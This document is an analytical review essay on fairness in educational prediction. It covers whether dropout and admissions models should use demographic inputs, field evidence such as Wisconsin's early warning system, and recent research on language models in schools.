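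Yu and colleagues interpret the shift as a marginal gain in fairness because it works against existing inequities. This is reasonable if a high rank brings stigma, lower expectations or probation. But they also describe the purpose of dropout prediction as offering students early support, in which case a lower rank means less support. Suppose the university in the example has 20 tutoring places for the students at highest risk. The model that uses only grades ranks the 80 students with low grades equally, so a random draw among them would give first-generation students about 15 of the places. With the extra input, first-generation students would get none, although they account for 23 of the 39 dropouts. The tutoring would then reach 8 future dropouts on average instead of 7.25.

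The real shifts were much smaller. The largest difference between two groups was about 165 places on a list of 6,939, and it did not significantly change which students the model flagged. The direction of a shift does not show whether it is fair. A university would also need to know whether students with the same score drop out at the same rate in each group, the comparison Bird and colleagues made in Virginia. The AWARE model corrects an error if the BLIND model overstates the risk of first-generation students, but otherwise it only moves help from them to other students.

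### The case for and against demographic predictors

Yu and colleagues concede that their results give no clear answer to the question in their title, but they still prefer to include the attributes because they see a weak compensating effect and no loss of accuracy. They also argue that a model with these inputs can reflect structural inequality, for instance by letting the same test score mean different things for different groups. Most contentiously, they argue that leaving the attributes out could be seen as subscribing to a "colorblind" ideology that preserves the status quo.

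Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues (2023), in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, reply that a university can leave race out of a model's inputs without ignoring race, because it can still use race to audit the model or to constrain the model's errors during training. They accept that a model without race might lead a principal to blame students for problems that racism helped to cause. But a model that lists race as a risk factor might lead the same principal to blame a group's culture. The outcome depends on how staff interpret the output, and nobody in this exchange has measured that.

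Their practical objection is that demographic inputs make predictions harder to act on. A school can try to reduce a student's absences but can't change the student's race. If homelessness causes both absence and dropout, a model that includes homelessness may give absence less weight, and staff may overlook absence even though they could do something about it. The predicted risk may also stay high after the school has helped, because the attribute hasn't changed. A school could avoid part of this problem by showing staff only the factors they can influence, though the demographic inputs would still affect the model's weights.

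Baker and colleagues also worry about biased outcomes. They recall a study by Wolff and colleagues in which a model predicted course grades better with a demographic input. When questioned at a conference, the researchers said the input was race. Among students with the same assignment grades and participation, those from a disadvantaged group got lower course grades. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that instructors were biased. If they are right, the more accurate model had learned the instructors' bias, and warning those instructors that the students were at risk could have reinforced that bias.

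The strongest argument against demographic inputs is that when the outcome is biased, as a grade may be, adding race can teach the model the bias. This argument is weaker for dropout, which depends less on an instructor's judgment than a course grade does. Adding race can also help correct bias in the other inputs. If instructors grade one group too harshly but its members leave no more often than others, a model that uses only grades will overstate their risk of dropping out, and adding group membership can correct for this. In the data from Yu and colleagues, including demographic attributes did not raise the relative risk of the groups that dropped out more.

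Baker and colleagues also object that demographic categories are crude, whatever outcome a model predicts. Nearly 40% of the students recorded as Black or African American in Seattle speak a language other than English at home, so one variable groups together students with very different lives. Using demographic group as an input can also make the model too optimistic about a failing student from a group that usually does well. Baker and colleagues allow exceptions, such as recommendations where the student makes the final choice, but they want researchers to justify each one.

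Baker and colleagues would treat an input that only stands in for race, such as a postal code, like race itself. But they would consider keeping a variable like disciplinary incidents, even if race influences it, because it also predicts dropout in its own right and a school can address it. Distinguishing these two kinds of input requires knowing what causes what, which is rarely clear from student records.

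Pan and Zhang (2024), in *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts*, found that the effect of removing race and gender depended on the model. They used a national survey of American ninth-graders with 17,332 usable records, 2,714 of them from students who had at some point dropped out. Removing the two attributes hardly changed a neural network's recall (72.4% with them, 73.7% without) but raised a logistic regression's from 49.0% to 60.4%. Two extra inputs rarely lower recall that much, and the artificial dropout records that Pan and Zhang added to the logistic regression's training data may be partly responsible.

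The researchers tested fairness by checking whether a model treated two groups differently after controlling for family background, earlier mathematics achievement and school engagement. The neural network that used race and gender as inputs showed no significant difference between boys and girls, but it treated Black and White students differently at thresholds below about 0.51, and Asian and White students differently between 0.35 and 0.80. Without those two inputs, the racial differences almost disappeared, but a gender difference appeared at thresholds from about 0.48 to 0.63.

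The improvement on race is not very surprising, since removing race takes away the model's most direct way of giving different predictions to students who match on the three controls. The new gender difference is more informative because it shows that removing an attribute can create a disparity as well as reduce one. Pan and Zhang report where the differences were significant but not how large they were, so the test may have had too little power to detect differences at the thresholds they call "safe".

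A university predicting dropout has little reason, on grounds of accuracy, to prefer a model with demographic inputs or one without them. The evidence Baker and colleagues review is mixed, and they suggest that demographic inputs may help more when a model has few others. A university with detailed academic records could reasonably start without demographic inputs and add them only if the simpler model misjudges a group's risk. It would still need to collect demographic data to check for this.

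### Admissions models learn past preferences

*Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023) tests a model that predicts a selective American college's admission decisions. The college had used SAT and ACT scores to sort applications into top, middle and bottom pools before staff read them all, and it needed another method when tests became optional. The researchers developed the model using 13,248 applications from 2019–20, without SAT or ACT scores. They kept 2,650 of these applications out of training to test it, and compared top pools of 1,509 applicants each.

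| Top pool chosen by | Share of admitted students it contained | URM | Female | Legacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | 82.5% | 8.7% | 28.6% | 3.6% |
| Model with sensitive attributes | 91.9% | 22.9% | 40.0% | 5.0% |
| Model without sensitive attributes | 87.1% | 14.6% | 31.5% | 5.0% |

Without the sensitive attributes, the model identified about 15 fewer of the 309 admitted students, and the shares of underrepresented minority and female applicants in the top pool fell sharply. The researchers removed race, sex, family income, parents' education, citizenship, region and other attributes together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of race.

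Hansol Lee and colleagues conclude that sensitive attributes improve both accuracy and equity. Accuracy here means agreement with the college's earlier decisions, and equity means resemblance to the class it admitted. URM applicants made up 14.6% of the test applicants and 26.9% of those admitted. A model given group membership will learn that pattern, whether or not it is justified. The model also learned to favor legacy applicants, who made up 3.0% of applicants but 5.0% of its top pool, and removing the sensitive attributes did not change that share. The researchers warn that careless use could cement existing inequities and recommend checking that the model still reflects the institution's values.

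After the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), colleges that had used race in ranking models had to remove it. *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, including Kizilcec, 2024) simulated that change using 59,833 applications to a selective, engineering-focused university. The study trained models on three admissions cycles and tested them on the 2022–23 cycle. It defined the top pool as the fifth of applicants with the highest predicted chance of admission.

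| Top pool chosen by | URM | Low-income | Average test percentile | Admitted or waitlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with all inputs | 53% | 31% | 97.0 | 47% |
| Model without race | 20% | 26% | 97.8 | 49% |

Removing 12 inputs about race and ethnicity reduced the share of underrepresented minority (URM) applicants by 62%. For comparison, removing the applicant's intended major left it at 52%. The average test score rose by roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT.

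The effect on diversity is large because URM applicants made up 16% of the applicants that year and 51% of those admitted, which gave the full model a strong pattern to learn. In the dropout study, the attributes barely helped predict the outcome, and removing them made almost no difference.

The title's claim about academic merit is harder to establish. Jinsook Lee and colleagues measured merit by test scores and by whether the university had admitted or waitlisted the applicant, and did not follow anyone into college. About a third of applicants in the test year had submitted no scores. The rest already scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement. Admitted students averaged 98.3, so the rise from 97.0 to 97.8 closed more than half the gap. The study supports the narrower claim that the top pool lost most of its URM applicants while its test scores rose slightly.

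The same study also shows how much a ranking depends on chance. The researchers retrained each model on 1,000 random resamples of the data. The top pool holds 20% of applicants, but with all inputs, only 9% landed in it almost every time. Without race, the figure fell to 5%. A consistent ranking is not necessarily fair, since a ranking by test scores alone would be perfectly consistent. But if another sample of the same records would have put an applicant in the top fifth, it is hard to tell her that she missed it on merit.

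Deleting race from the inputs may not be enough to comply with the ruling. Jinsook Lee and colleagues point out that a model trained on past admissions decisions could continue affirmative action, because those decisions took race into account. They therefore also trained models to predict whether an applicant would be admitted or waitlisted, an outcome that race seemed to influence less. Removing race from these models still lowered the share of underrepresented minority (URM) applicants.

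These simulations cover only the order in which staff read applications, and they assume that a college changes nothing else. California banned race-based admissions at its public universities in the late 1990s, and Gupta reports in *California's long-standing affirmative action ban hints at what's to come* that race-neutral alternatives there have fallen far short. But *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets* estimates that UCLA raised the URM share of its admitted students by about 3 percentage points under the ban by adopting a holistic process in 2006. The simulated 33-point drop in the top pool is best read as the effect of deleting inputs, not as a forecast of who will enroll.

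### Limited places make admissions harder to predict

Most admissions models also have a weakness unrelated to race. They score each applicant separately, but a college with limited places compares applicants with one another, so the same application could succeed one year and fail the next because the other applicants were different. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, proved that scoring applicants and taking the top ones can reproduce a college's decisions for every possible applicant pool only if the college uses a single ranking. A school that fills half its places by English scores and half by mathematics scores uses two rankings, so a new applicant who is strong in English displaces a different person than one who is strong in mathematics would.

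They tested the consequences on applications to 199 New York City high school programs. They simulated decisions from the programs' published rules, so that only the applicants changed, then trained models on 2021 applicants and gradually replaced them with 2022 applicants. Accuracy barely fell for rules that used a single ranking, but fell further for rules that combined several, such as those that reserve places for students with low, medium and high grades.

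A college that wants a balanced class is unlikely to work from a single ranking. Hansol Lee and colleagues give the example of a cellist whose admission lowers the chances of other cellists. They trained and tested their model on applicants from the same year, so its 91.9% may be optimistic for a later year. Jinsook Lee and colleagues did test on a later year, but it was the last admissions cycle before the ruling. A college using such a model now would face both new applicants and new rules. Dong and colleagues studied high schools with explicit formulas, so their results do not measure how much accuracy a college with holistic review would lose.

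## From prediction to action: field evidence and equity-aware design

When a college ranks applicants with a model, the ranking strongly influences who gets in, but in student support, a prediction makes a difference only if someone offers help and the help works. Kizilcec has studied whether such help works in experiments with online students. The best evidence from outside his own work comes from Wisconsin, where public schools received dropout predictions for about a decade.

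### Matching help to students

In *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020) tested brief psychological exercises in 247 online courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford. The study ran for two and a half years and included about 250,000 students from nearly every country. Similar exercises had worked well in a handful of earlier courses. According to *Digital Choice Architecture in Medical Education*, prompts to plan one's studies had raised completion by 29% among committed students. The researchers therefore expected medium to large effects, but the average effects were up to ten times smaller than in the earlier courses.

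Two types of exercise helped under some conditions:

- **Self-regulation exercises**, such as planning prompts, made students more active in the first few weeks but did not raise completion.
- **Value-relevance exercises**, which ask students to connect a course with things they care about, raised completion among students in developing countries. They closed the gap with students in richer countries, but only in courses that had such a gap.

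The second result is a rare case of what Kizilcec and Lee call equity, where the group that started lower gains more. It is also more credible than most subgroup findings, because the researchers registered new hypotheses before each wave of data collection instead of searching for patterns afterward.

An instructor would need to know in advance whether a course will have a gap, and machine learning was little help in predicting this. In their chapter, Kizilcec and Lee report that even the best models for choosing an exercise for each student did no better than giving everyone the same exercise or picking one at random. Targeting helps only if the exercises affect students differently and the data can be used to predict which one will help each student, so there is little to gain if every exercise has little effect on nearly everyone.

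Other kinds of help have proved easier to target. Schmucker (2025) trained a policy to choose between forms of assistance, such as hints and keyword definitions, for students working on practice questions. In more than 166,000 live sessions, students learned more under this policy than when the system chose at random. One likely reason is that researchers can see within minutes whether a hint helped with a practice question, while course completion takes weeks and depends on many other things. Random choice is also a weak baseline, since a policy can beat it just by dropping the worst options for everyone.

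*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) examines reminders to apply for student aid. Sending reminders to the students whom a model expected to benefit most did significantly better than choosing students at random, while sending them to those at highest risk, the students least likely to file, did very poorly. If a reminder raised the chance of filing from 5% to 6% in a high-risk group and from 50% to 60% in a lower-risk group, sending a thousand reminders to each would produce 10 extra applications in the first group and 100 in the second.

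A dropout model ranks students by risk, so even if its recall is equal for every group, a college using it could send help to students for whom that help does nothing. Ranking by expected benefit can also be unfair. In the student-aid study, reminders had smaller effects on students who were not enrolled at the time, so this ranking would tend to pass them over. A college that wants to help those students would need to offer them something other than a reminder.

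### Explaining an algorithm's grade

Students may also respond to the algorithm itself, especially when its result disappoints them. Kizilcec tested this in *How Much Information?* (2016), an experiment in an online course where students graded one another's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh or unreliable graders.

The idea for the experiment came from a class in which some teaching assistants had graded more harshly than others. Students calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction, then got upset again when they saw the original and corrected grades side by side. Kizilcec reproduced these stages by randomly assigning 103 learners to three levels of transparency. Learners at the low level saw only their grade and were told it came from peers. Those at the medium level also read a short explanation of the adjustment, and those at the high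 level also saw each peer's raw grade and how the algorithm had changed it.

The learners then rated their understanding of the system, its fairness and accuracy, and their trust in their peers' grading. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted learners as disappointed if they had graded their own essay more than two points above the grade they received.

| Transparency | Average trust, disappointed learners | Average trust, other learners |
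|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system much less than others at the low and high levels of transparency, but not at the medium level. Kizilcec concludes that designers should explain the procedure without giving people too many details about the outcome.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. The six cells of the table average 17 people each, and the gap closed at the medium level partly because trust among the other learners was about half a point lower than at the low level. The medium explanation also presented the adjustment as a correction for unfair graders, so it may have reassured learners rather than informed them. Kizilcec accepts that this framing may have been necessary.

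Students' trust in an algorithm is not evidence that it is fair, because the same explanation might have calmed them even if the algorithm had been biased against them. Transparency can also change behavior in unwanted ways. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found that isolated transparency measures around algorithmic scores can have considerable side effects, with implications for feedback loops and for how far people defer to the algorithm. A university that shows students their dropout risk should test how seeing it affects them, as well as whether they trust it.

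### Wisconsin's early warnings

By 2015, more than half of American public schools had some kind of early warning system for dropout. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) used over 40 inputs, including race, family income and test scores, to estimate each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It labeled about 11% of students high risk and 6% moderate risk. Counselors mainly used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

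*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compares the predictions for about 215,000 students with their outcomes. The system ranked students fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and just under 70% of high-risk students. Some of the high-risk students who graduated on time may have done so because of the help they got.

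To find out whether the label helped, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. A student was labeled high risk if their predicted chance of graduating, plus a small margin for error, was below 78.5%. Students just below and just above the cutoff are nearly identical except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates there is probably an effect of the label.

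| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Students near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

An increase of 4.8 points would be large. Perdomo and colleagues compare it to moving a student from a school at the 35th percentile for graduation to one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect, even though the analysis covered only districts that used the system.

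The estimate also applies only to students near the cutoff, not to those at the greatest risk, and it compares one label with another rather than the system with no system. It therefore doesn't show whether Wisconsin should have had the system. A counselor who looked at the underlying score would have treated students on both sides of the cutoff alike, which would hide any benefit.

Nobody can say which kinds of help worked, either. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and that there was no systematic data on how they responded.

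Randomized trials elsewhere have been only slightly more encouraging. In the largest that Perdomo and colleagues review, about half of 73 Midwestern schools adopted an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly less common in those schools, but suspensions and low grade averages were not. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the same trial also reduced course failure. One year is too short to show an effect on graduation.

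The Wisconsin scores also had a fairness problem that a common audit, comparing average accuracy across groups, would have missed. The scores were too low for everyone, but less so for non-White students, so on average they were more accurate for those students. However, a White student and a non-White student from groups with the same 80% graduation rate would have had scores of about 0.35 and 0.6, respectively. Schools that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White student first. Bird and colleagues recommend comparing students at equal risk in this way, which here shows a disadvantage for non-White students where average accuracy suggests an advantage.

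The label itself may have harmed students. Two former students told The Markup, in *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), that such a system marks students down before they have had a chance. Graduation rates would not reveal that feeling, and two interviews are too few to establish how common it is.

### Flagging students or funding schools

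Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions. Its districts are highly segregated by income and race, and students within a school differ little in ways that predict graduation. Once a model had information about the school and district, adding individual records improved it only slightly. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the state could have targeted help just as effectively by choosing schools, at lower cost and with a rule anyone can understand. Their argument depends on help working equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. If tutoring works only for students on the verge of leaving, a program for a whole school would spend much of its money on students it doesn't help. Flagging individual students has the same problem, since many high-risk students graduated,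 but the problem may be smaller. They also warn against applying the conclusion to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

Their finding is a concrete example of the critique in *Beyond "Fairness"*. Madaio and colleagues argue there that an educational algorithm can perform equally well for every group and still reproduce injustice, because the injustice lies in ordinary institutional routines and not in the model's errors. They cite standardized tests, which once asked about polo and regattas. Test makers responded to such bias by checking questions for statistical differences between groups. This made the tests more even, but it drew attention away from how to define ability, whether the prediction was worth making, and whom a test might harm even when it worked as intended.

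The same could happen with dropout. If Wisconsin had corrected its scores so that students at equal risk got equal scores, the model would have passed the audit, but counselors would still be looking for at-risk individuals and the five schools would not have changed. The correction might make things worse if officials thought that passing the audit meant they had dealt with inequality. Madaio and colleagues therefore want people to consider refusing or dismantling some systems.

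Kizilcec and Lee anticipate part of this. They acknowledge the importance of addressing the systemic injustice behind unfair algorithms, but maintain that computational research can contribute to social change. They give this point only two sentences and one citation, to a paper whose first author is Rediet Abebe. Abebe also worked on the Wisconsin evaluation, which is a very good example of their point. In it, the researchers used a decade of predictions to argue that the state should focus more on schools and less on predicting individuals.

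The critics are right that a school should ask whether a prediction is worth making before asking whether it is fair. But if the school decides against making it, counselors with too little time to see every student will still have to choose whom to see. Without comparisons between groups, nobody will know whether the counselors' judgment is fairer than the algorithm's.

### What buyers should ask

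For schools that do use such systems, Kizilcec and Lee end their chapter with practical advice. Many schools buy their software, so much of it consists of questions for vendors:

- How does the system define student success or failure?
- Which sources of student data does it use?
- How did the vendor choose the students in the training data?
- What did the vendor do to correct bias in that data?
- Did the vendor set fairness requirements for the model, and how does it evaluate their effects on students, instructors and administrators?

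They recommend testing for discrimination at each of their three steps, so that developers find a problem where it arises. In measurement, developers may need to oversample small groups and look for gaps in the records, since non-traditional students are more likely to lack test scores. In model learning, developers should document how they cleaned the data and report accuracy by group. In the action step, schools should keep monitoring the system and tell users what it is for. Free software such as Aequitas and AI Fairness 360 lets vendors and outside auditors compute several fairness measures at once.

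Kizilcec and Lee also expect that vendors may one day have to supply a fairness report with benchmark results. Such a report would be useful, but a school should also ask for the same figures on its own past students. The vendor's figures describe the vendor's test students, and error rates depend on the threshold the school chooses.

Audits also need repeating because successful help changes the data used to train the next model. If some high-risk students graduate because they were helped, the next version of the model learns to rate similar students as low-risk. A school that then withdraws the help could lose the gain. *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (2026), a review, finds that many fairness methods address a single decision and overlook long-term effects, and that they often need sensitive data that schools may not have.

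The biggest question missing from the list is whether flagged students end up better off than similar students who aren't flagged. Wisconsin could not answer this with confidence after nearly a decade. The chapter does offer a way to answer it. Kizilcec and Lee note that assigning help with some randomness allows credible causal conclusions, though they mention this only in connection with counterfactual fairness. A college with 100 tutoring places and 200 students of similar risk could draw lots for the places and compare the results by group. A lottery is hardly less fair than a cutoff that separates students whose scores differ by a fraction of a point.

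### From flags to language models

Since the chapter appeared, Kizilcec's work on equity has moved toward generative AI, including related research on cultural bias in language models. In *Advancing equity and inclusion in educational practices*, an editorial on AI systems that support educational decisions, Viberg, Kizilcec and colleagues (2024) call for evaluating both a system's targeted effects and its effects on education as a whole. They also ask what decisions AI supports and whose goals take priority. The editorial goes beyond the measures in the chapter and is close to what Madaio and colleagues demanded three years earlier.

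A 2024 paper by Jinsook Lee, Kizilcec, and colleagues extends the chapter's approach to language models by mapping possible sources of bias at each stage of a model's life cycle. This helps developers locate problems in a model, but it can't show what happens in a classroom, where teachers see other problems.

For *Don't Forget the Teachers*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025) interviewed people at six educational technology providers and 23 educators between November 2023 and February 2024. The providers focused on harms they could measure from a model's output, such as biased or toxic text, privacy violations and false statements. Educators felt best able to handle these harms themselves. They worried more that the tools would hold back learning and social development, add to their workload, reduce their autonomy and worsen existing inequalities. Providers mostly had no way to measure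 these effects.

The sample of 23 educators is small, and the researchers recruited most of them through professional networks and referrals. Fourteen had a positive opinion of language models, so the concerns did not come mainly from opponents. The interviews are almost three years old, and both the tools and teachers' experience with them have changed a lot since. But the mismatch is easy to believe, because a company can test its model's output in an afternoon, while effects on learning take months to show and effects on inequality between schools take years.

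Harvey and colleagues conclude that better design can't prevent some of these harms, and they assign responsibility for them to school leaders, regulators and researchers. They also write that education "is not a prediction problem", since its aim is to help people learn. This is a shift in emphasis from Kizilcec's earlier audits, which took the prediction task as given. Those audits remain relevant because universities still use predictions to allocate help.

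Research on these concerns is still limited. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence in a collection of more than 800. None of the 20 was a high-quality study of students in American schools. Many studies were short, and some lasted only a single 20-minute session. Students generally did better at mathematics practice, programming and writing while they had the AI tool, but results were mixed when they had to work without it.

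Fesler and colleagues found almost no evidence on equity. They think AI could narrow gaps by giving students good individual support or by helping less experienced teachers, provided that poorer districts can afford tools designed for education. Access is already uneven. *What Happens When AI Outruns Title I Schools?*, a November 2026 essay by Gonzalez, a teacher at a school with many low-income students, cites a University of Chicago study that found less use of AI in schools with more disadvantaged students. Those students are missing out only if the tools produce lasting gains in learning, which the causal studies have yet to establish for American schoolchildren.
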